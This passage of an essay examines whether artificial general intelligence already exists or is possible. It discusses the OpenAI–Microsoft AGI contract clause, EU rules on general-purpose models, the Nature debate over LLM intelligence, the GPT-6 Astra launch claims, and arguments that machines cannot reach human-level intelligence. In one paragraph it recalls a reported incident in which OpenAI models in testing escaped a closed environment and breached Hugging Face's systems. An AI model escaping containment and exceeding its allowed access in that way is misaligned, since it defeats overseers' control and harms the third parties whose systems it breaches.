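In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial condition to their definition of AGI the year before. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explains that OpenAI's systems also had to be able to generate about $100 billion in returns, the maximum profit to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The sum may be a poor measure of intelligence, but it made sense as a contract term because it protected the investors from losing their rights before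 OpenAI's technology could repay them in full.

Even this condition left room for argument. According to Willison's quotation from the report, it concerned the "ability to generate" the profits, so someone would have had to predict future earnings, not just check past ones. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

In October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Three things still depended on AGI:

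- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would remain the exclusive host of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products would now last until 2032, even for models that OpenAI built after reaching AGI. The companies announced that a panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI, but not what standard the panel would apply. They also made the panel's decision less important by adding fixed dates. They limited Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration by setting thresholds for computing power, which is much easier to measure than intelligence.

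OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence until 2032. Microsoft's summary does not mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there was no longer a panel, or any formal duty for OpenAI to announce AGI.

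Brockman confirmed the change on 3 September 2026, when he ended a press briefing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept related to the company's mission. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel and could have ended payments to Microsoft.

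The clause's history is good evidence that the definition of AGI was too imprecise for a contract worth billions of dollars. The companies first added a sum of money, then a panel and dates, and finally relied on dates and a cap alone. This history is weaker evidence that they dropped the clause because of the imprecision, since they had other reasons to renegotiate. Exame mentions that OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud companies and prepare for a stock market listing. The clause's failure also doesn't imply that AGI is impossible. Two companies could just as easily fall out over a contract that expired when a country "became a democracy", even though democracies exist.

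### General-purpose models in EU law

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and does not use AGI as a threshold. It defines these models as ones that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems. "Significant" and "wide range" are as vague as the terms used to define AGI, so regulators rely partly on the amount of computation that a developer uses to train the model.

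The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. Its provider must also test the model for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering.

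Training compute is not a valid measure of generality or danger. A better training method can produce a more capable model with fewer operations, and an inefficient one can cross the Act's threshold without producing a very capable model. But developers can estimate compute before training ends, and it is measured the same way for every company. The Act also allows for mistakes by letting a provider argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, or change the threshold as technology improves.

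Many laws draw lines in this way. People don't become wiser on their eighteenth birthday, but a country that wants to keep children from voting has to choose an age. "General-purpose artificial intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" describe many of the same systems, and Toner jokes that the first is "obviously a totally different thing from" the second. But when a law uses the first phrase, a regulator can require a company to test its model without first deciding whether the model is as intelligent as a person.

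## The argument that general AI already exists

Some researchers argue that machines are already as intelligent as people. Krakauer traces the explicit claim to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen made a more careful version of the claim in a short *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). They argue that the LLMs of early 2026 were already AGI.

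### The inference from behaviour

Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence means having abilities in many fields, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and performing well in them, to about the degree that an individual person does.
2. People recognise general intelligence in each other from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
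3. Current LLMs behave in comparable ways.
4. Behaviour that is good evidence of general intelligence in a person is also good evidence of it in a machine.
5. Current LLMs therefore have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues set no exact threshold, because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. They rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it however well it calculates. They also compare the machine with one person at a time. No surgeon knows every branch of physics, so they don't require that of a machine either. Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, lists other things they consider unnecessary, including freedom from error, a humanlike way of thinking and superhuman ability. They assume that people are generally intelligent, and set aside LeCun's view that nobody is.

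Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. It is named after the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to see whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judge that the best LLMs reach the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because few people ever reach it. Direct evidence for the lowest tier comes from a Turing test reported in March 2025. Johnson recounts that participants judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, a much higher rate than for the actual humans.

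### Bodies, goals, errors and slow learning

Chen and colleagues spend much of the comment answering people who think general intelligence requires something LLMs lack, such as a body. They reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They consider the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias.

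In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story objects that this argument uses two standards of intelligence. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This definition is itself anthropocentric. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so the alien on the radio might be intelligent and still not have AGI by this definition.

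They can answer by separating the mental part of a task from the physical part. A paralysed chess player can still choose the moves, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition for a similar reason. But a potter's work is harder to separate this way, because she judges the clay partly with her hands. If there are many such tasks, a disembodied system cannot do "almost all" of what people do, and Story's objection still holds.

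Will Conner, another commenter, thinks the reply misses why people care about bodies. A body lets a creature act, see what happens and adjust. Software can provide some of this too. For example, a coding agent, an LLM that can write and run programs, runs its code, reads the error message and tries again.

Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs do not form independent goals and typically act only when a user starts a task. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source that answers accurately but only when asked. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* replies that general intelligence requires the ability to decide what is worth doing, because it includes coping with new situations in which nobody has specified a task. The commenter adds that the oracle had its own purposes and chose to wait for questions.

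This objection confuses choosing a final goal with working out the steps towards one. A night nurse told only to keep the patients safe has to realise for herself that a smell of smoke matters more than the medicine round. She must set intermediate goals, though she did not choose the overall one. Another commenter in the same thread points out that reasoning models already appear to set subgoals and return to them when another approach fails. Some take steps that nobody wanted. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) recalls the disclosure in July 2026 that OpenAI models in testing had escaped from a closed environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. That is weak evidence that the models have purposes of their own, but it counts against the idea that they can only wait for instructions.

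LLMs also make up facts and state them confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Chen and colleagues answer that people have false memories and biases and are often just as confident. Elisa Freschi objects at Daily Nous that the comparison relies on an ambiguous word, because a model that picks the wrong statistical match makes mistakes unlike a person's. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, while an LLM's errors are unpredictable. This is a serious fault in a tool, since users can't tell which answers to check, but it does not settle whether LLMs have general intelligence. David Duffy compares LLMs to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have vague memories and cannot recall earlier conversations, and he does not think such deficits show a lack of general intelligence.

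Their reply on learning is less convincing. Children learn concepts from a few examples, while LLMs need vast amounts of data, but Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. That is true of chess, but if both players took up an unfamiliar game, most people would bet on the faster learner, and performance at unfamiliar things is a large part of what "general" means. Chollet defines intelligence as speed of learning.

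A better reply is that a trained model can learn quickly even though its training was slow. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline to complete unfamiliar puzzle games. The comparison leaves out both what the model absorbed in training and what the human players had learned since childhood.

### Whether the term changed its meaning

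In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply they published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues reached their conclusion by weakening the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that some people have since redefined it as broad success on tests or the ability to do paid work.

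Gubrud's definition already referred to the work that machines could take over, so the economic meaning is as old as the phrase. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning, although Legg and Hutter's measure counts only results. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, later in the reply, that definitions based on behaviour ignore the underlying process.

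Even so, Chen and colleagues chose a comparatively low bar. Google DeepMind's grading scheme classed LLMs as only "emerging" AGI, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that no deployed system had reached the next grade, "competent", when the scheme appeared. Someone using that scheme could agree that LLMs were a kind of AGI and still think they had a long way to go. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the comment, argues that human-level intelligence involves many intertwined abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. It also objects that the term "AGI" suggests the robots of science fiction. Chen and colleagues could accept most of this, since they explicitly distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, but their claim would then be more modest than their headline suggests.

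### High scores and reliable ability

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more persuasive when they dispute the premise that LLMs behave comparably to people. A benchmark tests a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train a model on questions very similar to those it will face. They cite a 2025 study in which medical AI models stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests that the models had not been using it. The models also became unstable when the researchers made small changes to the questions.

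They also describe an experiment that compared how people and LLMs judge the reliability of news sources. People and models often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the text they were given mentioned the uncertainty. A test that recorded only the verdicts would not have shown this difference.

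Mathematics supplies firmer evidence of depth, because a proof is right or wrong regardless of how it is written. By early 2026, LLMs had helped to solve several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that some of these were obscure and not especially difficult. A research paper on such solutions, quoted at Leiter Reports, likewise warns that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions it solved, one of which turned out to follow from an offhand remark in a 1981 article. Several solutions announced as new were already in print.

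The best defence of Chen and colleagues is that the expert tier never required originality. Most people with doctorates solve problems that another expert could have solved. Olympiad questions are also new each year, so a gold medal is hard to explain by memorisation. Some of the evidence of fragility comes from models that have since been replaced, though it would take new tests to show that their replacements are not fragile.

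This defence doesn't justify inferring an LLM's untested abilities from its tested ones, as people do with each other. A manager who talks to an applicant for half an hour learns a lot about abilities she has not tested, because people's abilities tend to go together. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories, which shows how badly the same inference can fail with a machine. Good results in some fields are therefore weaker evidence about the rest for an LLM than for a person, and an evaluator has to test an LLM on far more things. Chen and colleagues think LLMs have already passed a broad enough range of tests, and point out that people credit each other with general intelligence on much less evidence.

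### A table with an answer to everything

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, rejects the idea that behaviour could be enough for intelligence. In his comments at Daily Nous and Leiter Reports, he imagines a huge look-up table that contains a suitable reply to anything a person could type, a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Ned Block. A machine that only found and printed the right entry would do as well as a person in any written conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent, because the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the entries.

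The example is an objection to any definition of intelligence as producing the right outputs, including the informal definition that Chen and colleagues start from. It is a weaker objection to their inference from behaviour, because evidence can be good without being conclusive. Smoke, for example, is good evidence of fire even though a theatre machine can produce it.

The size of the table also matters to that inference. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible messages of twenty words, roughly the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only one in a trillion made sense, the table would need 10⁶⁸ entries, and more to take account of what the person had said earlier. An LLM fits on a few hard drives, so it cannot be storing a reply to every message and must have some way of working replies out.

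Maudlin considers size irrelevant, because the example was meant to show that good output and intelligence are different. He adds that an unintelligent system with generally good output need not be larger than the universe, and he cites LLMs as proof. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen are arguing about.

Maudlin has a better argument against treating people and machines alike. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree. If a shopper learns that a nearby factory makes convincing imitations, a quick look is no longer enough, and wanting to check isn't prejudice. Maudlin thinks a fair judge has to take into account that other people have brains like ours and went through a childhood, and that engineers built LLMs. He would be more willing to credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, because it would presumably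 have evolved.

This is a good reason to reject the premise that the same behaviour is equally strong evidence in both cases. But a suspicious shopper can still cut the apple open, and researchers can similarly trace how an LLM's internal parts produce an answer. One commenter at Leiter Reports cites studies of this kind in which a model picks up a new pattern within a conversation and continues it, which is hard to describe as blending bits of remembered text. The commenter also mentions evidence that some models lack a systematic picture of the world they describe. Such findings could therefore strengthen or weaken the case for a particular model.

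### The known mechanism

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, argues that people attribute intelligence to each other because they have no other explanation for what people do. An LLM's output can be explained without mentioning understanding, because engineers built the model to predict the next piece of text using statistics. Vannacci concludes that the two cases are not comparable, and that nobody needs to look inside either to see this. He accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but argues that to establish it, someone would have to show that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

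"It predicts the next piece of text" describes the task an LLM was trained on but explains little about how it succeeds. A student who correctly predicts the last line of a proof may have memorised it or worked it out. According to Johnson, Bergen says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. The steps an LLM takes are what would distinguish reasoning from imitation, but Vannacci, who accepts that they are hard to retrace, treats this as a matter of detail.

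Even complete knowledge of the steps would not prove Vannacci right. The switching of transistors fully explains every move a chess computer makes, but the computer still looked ahead and anticipated the fork. If neuroscientists one day traced every thought to the firing of neurons, people would still be intelligent. It would also be strange to apply Vannacci's test to a machine that everyone agreed was intelligent, because its engineers could disqualify it by explaining how it worked.

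These replies are less effective against a related objection. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to build a system to produce humanlike language and then treat humanlike language as a sign of thought. This is persuasive for conversation, since a high score in the Turing test is weaker evidence of thought from a machine trained on people's writing than it would be from the alien on the radio. The objection is less persuasive for a correct answer to a new mathematics problem, because sounding like a mathematician isn't enough to get the answer right. Chen and colleagues' case therefore depends mostly on the expert tier, though they present the tiers as cumulative evidence.

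### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Seven months after the comment appeared, two executives made a similar claim with much less argument. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Greg Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets. In an interview he went further, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, whose company is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived".

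Both men have a commercial interest in people believing this, which is a reason to check the claim but not to think it false. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the *Nature* comment. If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI existed before Astra did, and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote at Leiter Reports that LLMs had already had human-level intelligence for more than two years. Anyone who dates AGI to Astra needs a standard that Astra meets and the models of February 2026 did not, and neither executive offered one.

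Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, but this would refute only the claim that Astra matches every human ability. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to OpenAI's own definitions. She said that anyone who calls a system "generally smarter than humans" has to specify which humans, at what, and with which tools. Sam Altman himself had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

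### What the proposed tests had found

A week after the launch, AGI Society, which is connected with the research conferences that popularised the term, published an analysis that the executives had left out. The society compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and found plenty of evidence on some abilities but none from Astra itself on others.

| Test | What it measures | Result for Astra |
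|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through typed computer commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in dozens of subjects | 57.2% |
| Imitation game (Turing) | Conversation at a human level | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something that the designers cannot account for | Evidence from earlier GPT models |

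OpenAI also reported 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores depend on how hard the designers made the questions, so change over time is more informative. When Humanity's Last Exam appeared in 2025, models answered between 2% and 14% of the questions correctly, according to a commenter at Leiter Reports, though Astra used tools. ARC Prize, which tested Astra on its puzzle games, said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

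To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must produce something that its design does not explain, which is close to what Vannacci wants. The test may be too easy for an LLM. If engineers can't trace how it arrives at its answers, they can't account for much of what it writes, including its mistakes. A result would therefore reflect the limits of their understanding as well as the machine's originality.

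Other proposed tests on AGI Society's list involve much more than work on a screen. The coffee test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. The Robot Student Test requires one to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines have to do the jobs that people are paid for. Scores in mathematics and computer use don't show whether a model could pass any of these tests, and AGI Society notes that Astra had not been directly evaluated on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Axios similarly wrote that it remained to be seen whether the model could avoid critical errors in ordinary work.

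A company whose systems can do many things between them does not necessarily have one system that can do them all. Within days of the two executives' statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. If mathematicians confirm it, the solution would be a candidate for the superhuman tier that Chen and colleagues did not require. But AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

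The list also includes a test by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who chose ten very different tasks and agreed that a system that completed at least eight would provide strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to the test when he responded to Huang. Ten tasks are a small sample, and someone else would have chosen different ones, but both sides can check the result against a standard chosen before anyone had seen Astra's scores.

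## Arguments that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence

To refute the claim that some machine could have general intelligence, a critic has to find an obstacle that no future engineer could get around. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed several. One would rule out general intelligence in every digital computer, another in every machine that is not alive, and a third only in machines that learn from examples.

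### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the 1960s, while teaching at MIT. Most researchers then worked on symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols that stand for facts. Dreyfus thought that this captured only a small part of intelligence. A learner driver may recite rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver changes gear without thinking, and notices a ball rolling into the road while ignoring the colour of the parked cars. Dreyfus believed that people get this sense of what matters from their bodies, goals and culture. His argument runs roughly as follows:

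1. Human intelligence depends on practical skills and on a sense of what matters in a situation.
2. Nobody can fully express these as facts and rules.
3. A computer can do only what the facts and rules in its program specify.
4. No computer can therefore have human intelligence.

The argument is meant to cover all digital computers, and its third premise was a fair description of symbolic AI. Dreyfus was also right to doubt the forecasts of his day. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, but no computer beat the champion until 1997. When Dreyfus lost a game to a chess program, his critics were delighted, though he protested that he had never said a computer could not learn to play. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the champion, searched enormous numbers of positions and had nothing like a grandmaster's feel for the board.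 The first premise describes how people do things, but a machine can sometimes get the same result another way.

Neural networks create a bigger problem for the third premise. A computer running a network follows exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. It can still learn to recognise faces from examples, and face recognition is a standard case of the know-how that Dreyfus had in mind. His argument therefore shows at most that programmers cannot write such skills out by hand, not that arithmetic cannot produce them.

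*Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) tries to extend the argument to deep learning and concludes that general AI is impossible in principle. One of Fjelland's reasons is that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words and so cannot write it into a program. A baker who can tell by touch when dough is ready may be unable to explain how. But a network trained on suitable examples does not need the explanation. Although written recipes leave out the feel of the dough, a robot with pressure sensors could record it.

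Fjelland also argues, following Dreyfus, that computers cannot reach human-level intelligence because they are not in the world. If being in the world means sensing and acting on physical surroundings, robots already qualify, and the argument applies only to software without a body. If it means having needs, a childhood and a place in a community, no present machine qualifies, but Fjelland would then have to show that a machine could not become competent without these things, not just that people become competent through them.

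### Whether engineers must model what they build

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith base their case on mathematics. In their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
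4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. General AI is therefore impossible.

Smith expects the barrier to last. In the University at Buffalo press release *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), he says that overcoming it would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. According to the release, engineers cannot build a machine to rival even a crow's cognitive performance. Smith describes general AI as beyond any machine, but the argument's premises concern only software and would not rule out a device grown from living neurons.

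The fourth premise is plausible if it refers to exact, long-term prediction. Weather is a complex system, and nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year. But a climate model can produce realistic storms, fronts and dry spells without matching the weather of any particular day. Similarly, a machine with general intelligence would need abilities like a person's but would not have to predict what any actual person will do next.

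The second premise is weaker still, because people often build things whose behaviour they cannot predict. Anyone can make a double pendulum by hanging one rod from the end of another, but its motion is so sensitive to how it starts that nobody can predict where it will be a few seconds later.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a pendulum only has to swing, while an intelligent machine has to do the right thing, and that engineers could not design it to do so without a model. But engineers can test many versions and keep the ones that work. Shepherds bred excellent sheepdogs this way with no model of a dog's brain, though they started with a brain that already worked. Training a neural network similarly relies on repeated correction, but it starts from random numbers. Without a predictive model, engineers cannot be sure how the machine will behave in situations they never tested. That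 is a serious safety problem, but it does not make the machine impossible to build.

The comparison with a crow is harder to judge. An AI system that proves theorems does not refute it, since a crow's talents include finding food in a strange town and handling objects with its beak. But the same examples are evidence against the idea that intelligence is a single scale, on which a machine would have to match a crow before it could do anything harder.

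### The argument from living bodies

Enactivism is the view that minds arise from an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. Its supporters often start from autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell continually makes the parts that keep it going, and if it stops, it dies. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living systems can set their own goals because they make themselves, whereas algorithms cannot. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, adds that things matter to an organism because it depends on its environment for survival. The argument they share has roughly this form:

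1. To be intelligent in its own right, a system must act for purposes of its own.
2. Only a system that has to keep itself in existence has purposes of its own.
3. Computers do not keep themselves in existence.
4. Any intelligence in what a computer does therefore belongs to the people who built or use it.

This argument rules out computers and ordinary robots but not every possible machine, because an artificial organism would satisfy the second premise. Bruiger doubts that anyone could make one but does not claim to have proved it impossible. He allows that a robot might assemble and repair itself, but its parts would not maintain themselves as an animal's cells do. Such bodies evolved as countless individuals lived, reproduced and died, and evolving robots the same way would mean destroying generations of them. He also warns that a machine with purposes of its own could pursue them against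 its makers' wishes.

One difficulty is that people did not choose their most basic purposes either. Natural selection gave them hunger and fear, so if goals that come from outside don't count, human goals don't count either. Enactivists can answer that a goal's origin is irrelevant and that what matters is whether the agent has something at stake. A person who ignores hunger dies, while a chess computer is unharmed when it loses a game. That difference is real, but it concerns whose purposes the intelligence serves and leaves open how much a machine with nothing at stake could do.

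Some writers who emphasise life separate intelligence from consciousness. *Life and experience as irreducible dimensions of nature* (2026) grants that AI exceeds human performance on a remarkable range of cognitive tasks, and denies only that it feels anything. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, likewise ties consciousness to living organisms and treats intelligence as a separate matter. Both views are consistent with a machine that could do every job while experiencing nothing.

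To show that computers cannot match human abilities, enactivists need a further premise about performance. Bruiger hints at one when he compares a baseball pitcher with a pitching machine. People call what both do "pitching", but he thinks the shared word hides important details. These details hardly matter to a batter who wants practice, but they matter when the ball is hit back, because only the pitcher can field it. Perhaps a body with needs gives a creature a flexibility that no device built for a purpose could have.

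A letter in *Nature* reportedly makes this case directly. Orange Pill Wiki's *Thompson's Nature Letter (2025)* dates it to January 2025, gives its title as "Why AI will never be able to acquire human-level intelligence", and names the authors as Federico Benitez, Cecilia Heyes, Gualtiero Piccinini and Evan Thompson, a leading enactivist. The wiki is a secondary source and gives no volume or page number, so these details need confirmation. It describes three abilities that LLMs appear to lack:

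- Generalisation is recognising an abstract pattern across different kinds of experience.
- Representation is having a model of the world good enough to anticipate the consequences of an action.
- Selection is picking out what is relevant from a flood of information.

According to the wiki, each of these depends on having a living body, which is why the letter's conclusion is that machines will never reach human-level intelligence, not just that they haven't reached it yet.

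LLMs' lack of these abilities in early 2025 does not show that machines can never reach human-level intelligence, since later systems might acquire them. The argument depends on the claim that only a living body could supply these abilities, which believers in human-level AI deny. Critics called the letter question-begging or impossible to falsify, but at least part of it can be falsified, because researchers can test generalisation. GPT-6 Astra has no body, yet it did well on ARC Prize's unfamiliar puzzle games. Games on a screen are a small sample of what people can do, but the result counts against the idea that generalising to new problems always requires a living body. Enactivists who reply that this was not true generalisation have to say what result would change their minds.

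Other arguments of this kind make narrower claims. *What Artificial Intelligence Is Missing* (2025) argues that AI lacks consciousness, motivation of its own and genuine understanding, but limits this conclusion to "current paradigms", which is compatible with the claim that machines could reach human-level intelligence.

### A proof about learning from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues present a mathematical proof that building humanlike AI by machine learning is intractable. They argue against the method of learning human behaviour from data, but still consider the idea that minds compute useful for cognitive science.

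They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find an algorithm $A$, with a description no longer than a set limit, that does better than chance. In simplified notation, it must satisfy

$$S(A) \ge C + \epsilon(n)$$

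- $S(A)$ is the algorithm's success rate, the probability that it does something humanlike in a situation drawn at random.
- $C$ is the success rate of pure chance, the share of all possible behaviours that would be humanlike in that situation.
- $n$ is the size of the problem, such as the length of the situation's description.
- $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the algorithm must beat chance. It can shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

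If a remark has 1,000 possible replies and ten of them are humanlike, picking at random succeeds 1% of the time. For a problem of that size, an algorithm that succeeds 1.1% of the time might be good enough. Dr Ingenia's method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of finding such an algorithm is not negligible. Because this standard is so low, a proof that nobody can meet it would be a powerful result.

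A problem is "intractable" if the time a computer needs to solve it grows too fast as the problem gets bigger. A method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000 steps when $n$ is 100, but one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, describes the result as NP-hardness. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved this. Guest concludes in ScienceBlog that the world would run out of natural resources long before machine learning got close to AGI.

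The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples that each pair a string of zeros and ones with a single yes-or-no label, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program always predicts the label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could solve it:

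1. She treats each string as a "situation" and each label as a "behaviour", and gives the samples to her method.
2. She tests the program it returns on new samples.
3. If the program is right on, say, 5,300 of 10,000, luck is a very unlikely explanation, so a perfect program must exist.
4. If repeated attempts never beat a coin toss, no such program exists.

Because Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her learning method cannot exist.

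Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the first step. The method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people. The proof uses the letter $\mathcal{D}$ both for the distribution of human behaviour and for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on many of these other distributions. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

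To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable too, yet neural networks have classified them successfully since 2012. The proof would even apply to the trivial task of sorting pictures into dark and bright ones by their average brightness.

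Human behaviour has much structure that a learner can exploit. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey the rules of grammar. Learning methods also have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to look for certain patterns. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suited natural images. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about all possible problems does not carry over to the problems people face.

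According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij's side answers that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, not completely arbitrary ones. He replies that this restriction still allows far too much, including the output of cryptographic functions that engineers designed to be unpredictable. A defender of the proof could add that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes such cases. But if the data show the person's working, the task may become much easier. If the person uses a secret random key, neither a machine nor another human could predict the coded message from examples, so a machine's failure to do so would not show that it is less intelligent than a human.

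Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that their result sets a minimum difficulty for real engineers, who lack Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions. Guerzhoy points out that her task is easier than theirs in some ways but harder in another, because her method must cope with distributions that no human produces, so the result does not set a minimum for real engineers.

Children provide a further reason to doubt the general conclusion, because they learn to behave like people largely from examples. Their evolved brains give them a head start, so they do not show that a machine could learn the same things from scratch, but they do show that human behaviour is learnable with the right inductive biases. In Neerlandistiek's summary, the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias is such an assumption. The theorem does not settle whether engineers can find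 biases good enough for general AI. Guerzhoy argues only that nobody has proved the task intractable.

### The brain as an existence proof

Believers often answer all these arguments by pointing to the human brain. They reason that:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems that obey the same laws as everything else.
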